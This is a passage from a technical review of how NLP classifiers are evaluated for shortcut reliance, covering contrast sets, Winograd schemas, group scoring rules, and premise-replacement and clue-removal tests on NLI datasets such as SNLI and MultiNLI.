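A classifier can get many of these pairs right without the norm. Given only the action, RoBERTa reached 84% accuracy on the norm-distance split, so by the bound above it classified both actions correctly in at least 68% of the stories.

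To test whether a classifier uses the norm, a tester would still have James walk his dog off the leash but replace the rule that pets belong on a leash with one that lets them run free. Sadhu and colleagues made this kind of swap in their audit of compliance guards. The swap works less well for norms such as keeping promises, because the opposite rule is so odd that the oddness itself might cause a wrong answer.

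### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that dataset makers edit some of their test items by hand, changing each as little as possible but usually enough to change the label. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Most of the wording stays the same, so clues in the original tend to remain while the right answer changes. Writing 1,000 edited items took roughly 17 to 50 hours for most datasets.

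They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong system of the time on each. Their group score, contrast consistency, counts a set only if the system gets the original and all the edited items right. The table shows the five datasets scored by accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Task | Edited items per set | Original test set | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
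| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 1.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

A sixth dataset tested whether a parser could identify which earlier word a phrase belongs to, as in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser attached 46.0% of the edited phrases correctly, but got both the original and edited versions right in only 17.3% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser relies mostly on the words before the phrase and can hardly change its answer when the phrase changes.

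The edited items might simply be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers took the test themselves on four datasets, each answering only items written by others. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited items, and on three of the four datasets the systems' scores fell much more. However, the researchers report human scores per item, not per set. On ROPES, a reading dataset, people got 76% of the original items and 73% of the edited ones right. If their mistakes were independent, they would get both an original and its edited version right only 55% of the time, so even a perfect reader of the text could not fairly be expected to match the labels in every set.

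Not every contrast set tests whether a classifier uses a particular field. One PERSPECTRUM edit changes the claim from "schools should require uniforms" to "schools should ban uniforms" and leaves the accompanying statement about uniforms alone, which tests whether the classifier uses the claim. In NLVR2, some edits change the sentence and others change a photo. A single consistency score over both kinds doesn't show which input a classifier fails to use, so testing one field would require scoring the edits to that field separately.

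### Crossing claims with evidence

The symmetric test set by Schuster and colleagues applies the rule to both the claim and the evidence in a fact-checking item. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence supports this. They wrote a second claim and second evidence in which he is American. Each claim agrees with its own evidence and disagrees with the other evidence, so every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes". Two people checked 285 of the 956 pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

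A BERT classifier given only the claim gets 61.7% accuracy on FEVER's development set, which has three labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three classifiers that also see the evidence. NSMN was then the leading FEVER system. Reweighting gives more weight during training to claims in which a give-away phrase occurs with an unexpected label.

| Classifier | FEVER | New pairs | FEVER, reweighted | New pairs, reweighted |
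|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

In a later comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), an ordinary BERT classifier got 55.1% on the symmetric set, and the best of several debiasing methods got 66.25%.

A classifier that ignores the evidence can get at most 50% on all four pairs, but the scores in the table seem to cover only the three new pairs in each group. On those three, NSMN would get 33% if it ignored the evidence. Schuster and colleagues chose originals that NSMN had labelled correctly, so it would repeat its answer when the original claim is paired with new evidence, where that answer is wrong. It would then get one of the two pairs with the new claim right. Its 58.7% is therefore good reason to think that it uses the evidence at least some of the time.

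They report no group score, and it can't be worked out from accuracy. NSMN could have got every pair right in 58.7% of the groups and every new pair wrong in the rest, or it could have made a mistake in every group. The four crossed pairs would also allow two separate scores, one for use of the evidence, based on pairs that share a claim, and one for use of the claim, based on pairs that share evidence.

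### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which decides what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The schemas were designed as pairs from the start, but researchers usually scored each sentence separately.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, give each group the score of its worst item:

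group score(*x*) = min over *j* of *f*(*x*ⱼ),

where *f* is any score for a single item. If *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average over groups is the group score as defined above. The same formula also works for tasks that give partial credit, such as translation.

They trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a large crowd-written collection of schemas, and tested it on WinoGrande and the expert-written Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). They also tested models without fine-tuning by replacing the pronoun with the right noun and having the model choose between the two deciding words, such as "large" and "small" in "the trophy is too …". The table gives the single and group scores in percent, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores with the formula for pairs.

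| Model and test set | Single | Group | Same answer to both twins | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained, WSC | 89.7 | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained, WinoGrande | 71.5 | 58.5 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, untrained, WinoGrande | 58.7 | 20.8 | 75.7 | 3.5 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained, WinoGrande | 52.8 | 7.6 | 90.3 | 2.1 |

On WSC, RoBERTa chose the same noun for both twins in every pair it failed. It never got a pair exactly backwards.

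Without fine-tuning, the models' group scores on WinoGrande are all below the 25% expected from guessing, although Elazar and colleagues describe their performance as random. ALBERT-base gave the same answer to both twins in nine out of ten pairs. It probably gave one of the two words a higher score in that kind of sentence, almost regardless of the noun.

A high group score can still come from artifacts if each item in the group contains one. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by deleting both nouns from the test sentences, so the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa, which had trained on whole sentences, still got both sentences right in 40.4% of the WSC pairs and 31.1% of the WinoGrande pairs. In one WSC schema, Sam has broken both ankles and walks with crutches, and "they" should soon be unnecessary. The word "unnecessary" fits crutches better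 than ankles regardless of the rest of the sentence. RoBERTa also got both trophy sentences right without the nouns, perhaps because that schema is famous and was in its pre-training text.

### Fixing the hypothesis and editing the premise

For SNLI, the field that classifiers are most likely to neglect is the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, built pairs that vary the premise and keep the hypothesis. He began by ranking two-word phrases *w* in the hypotheses by how strongly they indicate a label *l*:

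log count(*w*, *l*) × log [ p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ].

The logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list. The top phrase for contradiction is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in contradictions.

A language model then made small edits to the premises of items with such phrases so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. Two language models judged each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted. The resulting test set has 468 pairs. The table gives scores in percent for four classifiers built from ELECTRA-Small.

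| Classifier | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only baseline | 61.6 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Full-input classifier | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| … fine-tuned on edited pairs | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| … fine-tuned on edited pairs and SNLI | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The hypothesis-only baseline must score zero because it receives the same input for both items in a pair, and their labels differ. The full-input classifier gets both items right in 63.5% of pairs, so it clearly uses the premise. By the formula for pairs, it gets both wrong in only about 0.3%, so nearly all its failures are pairs with one right answer. This would happen if it sometimes relied on the hypothesis alone, but also if it got almost all the originals right and the edited premises were harder for it to process.

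Fine-tuning on 14,631 original items and their edited versions, mixed with a fresh sample of SNLI in each round, raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0% but lowered SNLI accuracy by one point. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have thought the classifier had become slightly worse.

The gain is far too large to be due to chance with 468 pairs, but it might not all come from better use of the premise. The same language model edited the premises in the training and test pairs, so a classifier could learn to recognise that model's style and, when it does, give the opposite of the label that the hypothesis suggests. This shortcut would also produce a high consistency score. Testing the classifier on pairs edited by people would show how much of the gain remains.

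### Larger groups

The ETHICS benchmark uses bigger groups. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses it to test whether language models can predict common moral judgements. In three of the benchmark's five parts, a model gets credit only if it is right about every item in a group. In the part on duties, someone asks "Could you walk my dog now?", and the model must judge several excuses, including that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago and that the neighbours don't walk theirs.

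The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 59.9% on justice, 64.1% on duties and 64.1% on virtues, where items are scored in groups. It got 85.1% on short and long stories about everyday right and wrong, which are scored individually. On a harder test set, filtered to remove easy items, it got 38.2% on justice, 37.2% on duties, 37.8% on virtues and 59.0% on the stories. Hendrycks and colleagues give no per-item accuracy for the grouped parts and no group score for the stories.

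These numbers are on different scales. If a classifier gets each item right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* items in a group right with probability *p*^*k*.

| Accuracy per item | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Random guessing gets 6.3% on justice and duties, which corresponds to guessing all four items in a group correctly. On virtues it gets 8.2%. Each virtues group pairs one scenario with five character traits, only one of which fits. A guesser who accepts each trait with probability 0.2 gets all five right with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%. ALBERT's 59.9% on justice would correspond to about 88% per item if its errors were independent. Justice may therefore be no harder for it than the everyday stories, although the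 scores differ by 25 points. The benchmark's overall average, 71.0% for ALBERT, combines per-item accuracy with group scores.

The grouping in ETHICS also doesn't test whether a classifier uses every field. Each duties group keeps the same request and varies the excuse, just as Moral Stories keeps the same norm and varies the action. A classifier that could tell a good excuse from a bad one by its wording would do well without reading the request.

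Real errors are rarely independent. Gardner and colleagues report a consistency of 59% for BoolQ, whereas independent errors would give about 17%, given the accuracies they report and sets of average size. The questions in a set share a passage, so a system tends to get them right or wrong together. In pairs with opposite labels, a system can instead be more likely to get one item wrong when it gets the other right, which is how a group score falls below chance.

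### Wrong labels

One wrong label is enough to make a classifier that understands the task fail the whole group. In *RAVEN-Bench*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check the answers to 1,200 questions about aerial videos and corrected 42 of them (3.5%). Errors at that rate would lower a perfect system's accuracy by 3.5 points. If they fell at random, about a quarter of the benchmark's groups of eight would contain at least one wrong answer.

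The same reasoning applies to smaller groups with noisier labels. The people who checked the symmetric FEVER set disagreed with 6% of its labels. A classifier that agreed with the labels as often as they did would get all four pairs right in only about 78% of groups. Testers should therefore have people answer whole groups, and score them the same way, before treating a group score as a measure of how well a classifier uses a field.

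### Partial credit

Counting only perfect groups discards information, especially when groups are large. Hu and colleagues compare three ways to score a model that answers *N* of a group's *K* questions correctly: *N*/*K* (linear), (*N*/*K*)² (squared), and 1 if *N* = *K* and 0 otherwise (all-correct). A model that answers four of eight questions correctly scores 50%, 25% and 0%, respectively. The table shows four models' average scores across groups, in percent.

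| Scoring rule | UniRS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 57.9 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 25.3 |
| Squared | 37.2 | 36.8 | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| All-correct | 23.4 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 2.2 |

The four models rank in the same order under each rule, although the scores differ greatly. The decimals in the last row are puzzling because, with 100 such groups in the benchmark, a single run can only produce a whole-number percentage.

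*Video-MME-v2* (2026), another video benchmark, puts related questions in groups of four and also squares each group's score to reward consistent answers. For questions that form a chain of reasoning, it counts only the correct answers before the first error, so a correct conclusion earns nothing if an earlier step was wrong.

The linear score has no advantage over accuracy for testing whether a classifier uses a field, and the two are identical when groups are of equal size. The squared score is better, but a classifier that ignores the field can still score above zero. In the phone example, the classifier that ignores the norm gets one of the two items right in each pair and so scores 25%, while random guessing scores 37.5% on average. Their all-correct scores are 0% and 25%, which makes the all-correct score the best choice for pairs whose labels differ. For larger groups, where few systems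 get everything right, the squared score can distinguish systems whose all-correct scores are all near zero.

### Consistent errors

Some consistency measures also give credit for wrong answers. Srikanth and Rudinger's *NLI under the Microscope* groups defeasible inference items by the statement that the update mainly affects. For the statement "The people are tall", one item describes hikers whose long legs step across several logs at once, and another describes workers who can easily touch the top of a train. All the models analysed in the paper answered the train item correctly, but several got the log item wrong.

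Their measure, inferential consistency, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two items about the same statement. If θ is the model's accuracy on the items about one statement, the measure is

E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²],

where E is the average over statements. A model that got every item wrong would score 100%, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 92.6% and an inferential consistency of 88.7%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 80.1% and 74.5%.

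These scores are hard to interpret even alongside the accuracies. If Llama's errors had nothing to do with which statement an item was about, two different items would agree with probability 0.801² + 0.199², or 68.1%. But the formula in effect also pairs each item with itself, and those pairs always agree. There are 1,761 items for 349 statements, or about five each, so roughly one pair in five is an item paired with itself. That raises the expected score to about 74.5%, which is the score Llama got. The same calculation gives 89.0% for GPT-4o. The check is rough because the groups differ in size, but it suggests that the scores mostly reflect accuracy.

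Srikanth and Rudinger also measured whether a model's answers were logically consistent. They split SNLI hypotheses into single statements and had each model label the whole hypothesis and its parts. A model that labels the hypothesis as entailed, for example, should label every part as entailed too. GPT-4o's answers were consistent for 87.9% of all items, and for 74.8% of the items whose overall label it got wrong.

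Other tests require the answer to stay the same. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis and kept only those that the NLI classifier itself judged equivalent to the original. They tested six classifiers trained on MultiNLI, each on items it had labelled correctly. At least one paraphrase changed the answer for an average of 12.9% of these items on MultiNLI and 23.7% on two other datasets.

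For RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, the rate was 11.6% and the ordinary accuracy 90.6%, so it would get an item and all its paraphrases right about 80% of the time. This is a useful measure of stability, but it doesn't test whether the classifier uses the premise, which never changes. A hypothesis-only classifier could pass, and one that always answered "neutral" would never change its answer. Adding an item with the same hypothesis and a premise that reverses the label would make both fail.

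## Does a high score without a field mean that the full classifier ignores it?

No, a high partial-input score shows only that a full-input classifier could do well without the missing field. Researchers have to test the full-input classifier to find out whether it ignores that field. In such tests on SNLI and MultiNLI, most classifiers responded to a changed premise in about 65% to 80% of cases, so they use the premise, but not reliably.

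### What the two scores imply

A full-input classifier learns from different input than a hypothesis-only baseline, so one that scores 55% on SNLI may have learned to compare the two sentences, only not very well. Researchers sometimes still read a baseline's score as evidence about other classifiers. Román Jaimes, whose hypothesis-only baseline got 61.6% on SNLI, writes that any score between the majority baseline and 61.6% probably relies on spurious correlations.

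Srikanth and Rudinger trained a baseline and a full-input classifier from RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. They call the field that the baseline keeps the target, and everything else the context. In SNLI the target is the hypothesis. In δ-SNLI, the part of the defeasible inference dataset that extends SNLI, the target is the update. The table gives accuracy in percent. (The paper's own table marks the baseline's input as C, for context, but the text makes clear that the baseline saw only the target.)

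| Dataset | Target only | Target and context |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 70 | 91 |
| δ-SNLI | 65 | 82 |

If no hypothesis-only classifier can get far above 70% on SNLI, then the full-input classifier, which gets only 9% of the items wrong, must sometimes use the premise. The baseline gets 30% wrong. Even if all the full-input classifier's errors are among those items, it still gets 21 of every 30 of them right, which it couldn't do without the premise.

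On the other 70% of items, the classifier might rely on clues in the hypothesis and use the premise only when those clues are weak, or it might use the premise throughout. It could score 91% either way. To tell which it does, a tester has to change the premises of items whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

Srikanth and Rudinger first made a simpler comparison of how confident each model was in the right label. They adjusted both models' probabilities so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. The full-input classifier was more confident on most test items. They rightly treat this as only a hint, because a classifier that used the premise only on the harder items could also be more confident on average.

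### Editing the context by hand

Their main experiment was a field replacement test. They edited the context, but not the target, so that a different label became correct. Unlike test-time removal, this keeps the input complete and normal-looking, but someone must write the new text and determine the correct label.

Srikanth and Rudinger chose test items that the partial-input baseline or fastText had labelled correctly, since these probably contained clues. They edited 300 SNLI premises, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. In δ-SNLI they edited 300 hypotheses and kept the premise and the update. In one item, the update is that blackout curtains cover the windows at a concert. This weakens the original hypothesis that the concert is at night, since nobody needs such curtains after dark, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it is during the day.

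One author made each edit and the other labelled the result without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.78 on SNLI and 0.76 on δ-SNLI. With equally common labels, that means they agreed on about 85% and 88% of the items, so even a careful human reader would score well below 100%.

The table shows how often the full-input classifier gave the new label, in percent. Each figure is the best of five runs.

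| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average over the six groups is 73%. On δ-SNLI, the classifier correctly labeled 76% of the edits from weakener to strengthener and 75% of the edits from strengthener to weakener.

FastText, which received both the context and the target, got only 16% of the edited SNLI items and 24.3% of the edited δ-SNLI items right, while random guessing would get 33% and 50%. So the edits did not simply introduce new words that predict the new label, and RoBERTa must have related the context to the target in some way.

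RoBERTa did worst on the items changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 21 of 50 right. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in this group it was 42%. The classifier kept answering "neutral" on many of these items. It may have learned to do so whenever the hypothesis contains a purpose or some other added detail, even if the new premise confirms it. Some of the edited premises may also make the hypothesis very likely without strictly entailing it.

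A failed edit doesn't always mean that the classifier ignored the context, because with three labels it can change its answer and still be wrong. The confidence figures for δ-SNLI, which has only two labels, are easier to interpret. Confidence in the old label fell after most edits, but in a small cluster of items it didn't change. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute this to strong clues in the update that go beyond single words.

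The paper's title, which ends "but they don't", is therefore too strong. Its conclusion is more careful and calls partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which justify a suspicion that the full-input classifier neglects the context but can't confirm it.

### Premises revised by crowd workers

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise SNLI premises without changing the hypotheses. The workers wrote one revision for each of the two labels that the original pair did not have. They also revised hypotheses without changing the premises. Three different workers then checked each label. The test set has 800 pairs with revised premises and 800 with revised hypotheses. BERT, fine-tuned on original SNLI pairs, lost more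 than 30 points of accuracy on the revised premises.

A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), reports that a BERT classifier trained on a subsample of SNLI scored 90% on ordinary test items, 79.2% on revised hypotheses and 66.9% on revised premises.

A drop of 23 points is large, but a classifier that ignored the premise would do far worse. If it got 90% of the original items right, it would repeat each answer for both revised premises. An answer that was originally right would now be wrong both times, and one that was originally wrong would be right for one of the two. Its accuracy on revised premises would therefore be half of 10%, or 5%. BERT's 66.9% is much closer to its accuracy on the original items than to 5%.

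Still, BERT lost 12 points more on the revised premises than on the revised hypotheses, and clues in the hypothesis could explain this. Workers who rewrote a hypothesis knew the new label, so they may have included the usual clues to it. A revised premise comes with the old hypothesis, whose clues still point to the old label. A classifier that relies partly on such clues would do better on the revised hypotheses, as BERT did.

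Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on the original and revised pairs together. BERT improved considerably on all the test sets, while a hypothesis-only network did hardly better than guessing.

### Replacing premises at random

Editing by hand limits a test to a few hundred items. Elazar and colleagues released an automatic alternative in November 2023 and revised it in October 2024. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test gives each hypothesis somebody else's premise:

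1. Run the trained classifier on the development set and keep the items for which it does not answer "neutral".
2. Replace the premise of each with the premise of a randomly chosen item.
3. Run the classifier again and record whether its answer changes.
4. Do this with five random premises per item and average the results.

If *f*(*p*, *h*) is the classifier's answer to premise *p* and hypothesis *h*, and *p*′ is a random premise, the score is

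attentiveness = P( *f*(*p*′, *h*) ≠ *f*(*p*, *h*) | *f*(*p*, *h*) ≠ neutral ).

Two unrelated texts should normally be labeled neutral, so a classifier that answered entailment or contradiction should change its answer when the premise is replaced with an unrelated one. The test leaves out items the classifier answered "neutral", because those answers should stay the same. A classifier that ignores the premise never changes its answer, so it scores zero.

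The test depends on random pairs being neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand for each dataset. For MultiNLI and two other NLI datasets, RTE and WANLI, they found that the answer should change in every case. With no errors in 50 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

SNLI failed the check because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of its random pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis describes a person in a hat walking over rough ground with a big bag. SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of one scene, so the right label is "contradiction". A classifier could therefore be right to answer "contradiction" both before and after a swap, so Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI.

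On RTE, a small dataset with two labels, attentiveness was between 97.0% and 100% for all ten classifiers that had learned the task. On WANLI it was at least 97.8%. Attentiveness on MultiNLI was much lower. The table gives these MultiNLI results in percent, next to each classifier's accuracy and the accuracy of a hypothesis-only baseline built from the same model.

| Model | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Full-input accuracy | Attentiveness |
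|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.6 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| BERT-large | 57.1 | 86.3 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 59.3 | 86.8 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.7 | 90.1 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa-base | 60.0 | 90.0 | 78.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 61.1 | 91.3 | 68.6 |
| T5-base | 57.9 | 85.8 | 81.3 |
| T5-large | 61.2 | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| T5-1.1-base | 56.4 | 60.9 | 46.9 |
| T5-1.1-large | 61.7 | 90.5 | 79.4 |
| Flan-T5-base | 57.6 | 86.1 | 81.8 |
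| Flan-T5-large | 61.5 | 90.4 | 77.1 |

T5-1.1-base has the lowest score, 46.9%, but it hardly learned the task. Its accuracy was 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% with the hypothesis alone. The other classifiers score between 64.3% and 81.8%. In five of the six families, the larger model is more accurate than the smaller one but relies less on the premise, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses the premise.

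The hypothesis-only baseline is not a much better guide. It beat the majority baseline by up to 26 points on MultiNLI, 10.5 on RTE and 7.4 on WANLI, which fits the pattern of attentiveness. But Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing, does not fit it. Baselines given only one of the questions beat the majority baseline by up to 15.6 points, so the full-input classifiers could have learned to rely on one question. They evidently did not, since they changed their answer for at least 97.1% of the random pairs.

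Elazar and colleagues give another example, the reading dataset SQuAD 2.0, where full-input classifiers were again almost fully attentive. The baseline scored up to 98.5% without the real passage, but it received a random passage into which the researchers had inserted the right answer. The answer probably stood out, so the 98.5% may have little to do with clues in the questions.

### What an unchanged answer means

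A classifier that gives the same answer for a random premise may be relying on the hypothesis alone, or it may be responding to unfamiliar input. People wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses after reading the premises, so even the neutral pairs are usually about the same subject, and a classifier trained on them gets few examples of unrelated sentences. It might label unrelated sentences as contradictions because they have no connection, which would mean that it uses the premise, though badly.

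The results for PAWS, a paraphrase dataset made by scrambling words, suggest that this does happen. RoBERTa-large got 55.8% from one sentence alone, exactly the majority baseline, so that sentence gave it no usable clues. Yet the full-input version still labeled 21% of the random pairs as paraphrases. Nearly all the pairs in its training data share most of their words, and it may never have learned to handle pairs that don't.

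The same doubt applies to the remedy that Elazar and colleagues propose. They added randomly paired sentences labeled "neutral" to the MultiNLI training data, which raised the attentiveness of T5-large from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its accuracy at 89.3%. The classifier may have learned to rely less on the hypothesis, or it may have learned only to answer "neutral" when the sentences are about different subjects. Testing it on premises with small edits that don't change the subject would distinguish these explanations.

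A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words would pass the test almost perfectly, because randomly paired sentences share few words. However, it would fail on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading. The test also can't detect when a classifier ignores the premise in items it labels as neutral.

### Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt

Elazar and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which they prompted with instructions and a few labelled examples instead of fine-tuning. The table shows the MultiNLI results in percent.

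| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

GPT-3 became more accurate and less attentive as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the dataset's labels from its training text, which would help on the original pairs but not on the random ones. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the fall in attentiveness, however, since any memorised labels would also have been available to GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt.

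Part of the fall could come from how the test selects items. Each score covers only the items that GPT-3 did not label as neutral under that prompt. If GPT-3 answered "entailment" or "contradiction" only in clear cases when the prompt had no examples, and more freely when it had some, the scores with examples would include harder items. The researchers repeated the test on a common set of items for the fine-tuned classifiers and found similar results, but they report no such check for GPT-3.

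Adding random pairs to the prompt helped less than adding them to the training data. In a separate run, a prompt with nine ordinary examples plus the random pairs raised attentiveness from 66.2% to 76.7% but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. A prompt with extra neutral examples and no random pairs reached 69.3% attentiveness, so the larger share of neutral labels may explain about 3 of the 10.5 points gained.

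### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that NLI classifiers use the context, while Elazar and colleagues conclude that whether they do depends on the data and the model. The two papers' tests differ in several ways.

| | Srikanth and Rudinger | Elazar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | Edited by hand | Taken from a random item |
| New label | Any | Neutral (or non-entailment) |
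| Items tested | Likely to contain clues | Not labelled neutral by the classifier |
| NLI datasets | SNLI, δ-SNLI | RTE, MultiNLI, WANLI |
| Rounds of training | 2 | 10 |
| Result for RoBERTa-base | 73% correct on edited SNLI | 73% changed on MultiNLI |

RoBERTa-base is the only model in both studies, and its results are almost the same. The closest match is with the SNLI edits that make the label neutral, on which it scored 76% to 78%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe a score of around 75%, which is far above the zero that a classifier would get if it ignored the premise but well below what a reliable one should get.

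The similar scores do not show that the two classifiers use the premise equally well, because Srikanth and Rudinger's test was harder. They picked items with strong clues, made changes that a careless reader could miss, and counted an answer only if it was the right new label. Noticing that a premise is about something else entirely should be easier, so the classifier trained on MultiNLI may neglect the premise more often than the one trained on SNLI, unless unfamiliar pairs confused it. Testing hand-edited MultiNLI premises would help settle this, since random premises don't work for SNLI.

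The results also depend on the labels. RoBERTa's worst result on SNLI, 42%, was on neutral items that the edits had turned into entailments. The random test would have missed this weakness because it never starts from an item that the classifier labels neutral and never turns one into an entailment.

### A premise with no information

A third kind of replacement gives every item the same uninformative premise. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every premise in a sample of SNLI with "Something is happening." The sample had 276 items from Gururangan and colleagues' easy subset and 285 from their hard subset.

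The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three systems gave the original label. The first is a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned for NLI. The other two have no NLI training and generate an image of the premise. In one, GPT-4o labels the hypotheses based on the image. In the other, a program ranks the hypotheses by how well they match the image, then labels the best match an entailment and the worst a contradiction.

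| System | Easy, real premise | Hard, real premise | Easy, empty premise | Hard, empty premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 98.9 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Picture and GPT-4o | 90.6 | 74.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| Picture and ranking | 70.3 | 69.1 | 42.0 | 29.8 |
| Always "neutral" | 31.9 | 24.6 | 31.9 | 24.6 |

Ignatev and colleagues measure reliance on the hypothesis by the gap between scores on the easy and hard items when the premise is empty. The gap is 23.3 points for RoBERTa, 8.5 for GPT-4o with pictures and 12.2 for the ranking method. They compare the scores with random guessing, which scores 33.3% on both subsets.

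When the premise is empty, "neutral" is the correct answer for nearly any hypothesis, so the scores should be compared with a perfect classifier's rather than with guessing. The accuracies reported for each label imply that 88 of the easy items and 70 of the hard ones were originally neutral. A perfect classifier would therefore match the original label on 31.9% of the easy items and 24.6% of the hard ones (last row). This gives a gap of 7.3 points without any reliance on the hypothesis, and GPT-4o's gap is hardly larger.

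RoBERTa matched about 142 of the easy items, and at most 88 of those can be neutral. It must have recovered "entailment" or "contradiction" from the hypothesis for at least 54 items, so it has learned some of the clues.

But, as with Tsuchiya's premises of unknown words, the classifier may use those clues only when the premise doesn't help. With real premises, this RoBERTa got 83.1% of the hard items right, where the clues tend to mislead. Editing the premise is a better test of normal use, since it gives the classifier good evidence that conflicts with the clue.

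### Removing one clue at a time

All these tests change the premise and check whether the answer changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead remove a suspected clue while trying to keep the correct label the same, then measure whether the classifier becomes less sure of that label. This can show whether a classifier uses any clues and which ones it uses.

A language model first proposed 625 patterns from MultiNLI training items without seeing the labels. Each came with a line of code to detect it, for example by looking for negation in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten of them.

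They then checked whether BERT-base and RoBERTa-base wrongly predicted the associated label more often when the pattern was present. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers. But items with a pattern may differ from others in further ways, so a second language model step rewrote items to remove the pattern, and a different model checked that the label still held. For a label *y*, the measure is the average of

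Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited item) − *p*(*y* | original item).

A clue counted as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. In the table, the odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the clue, and the change is BERT's average Δ*p* in percentage points.

| Clue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited items | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
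|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
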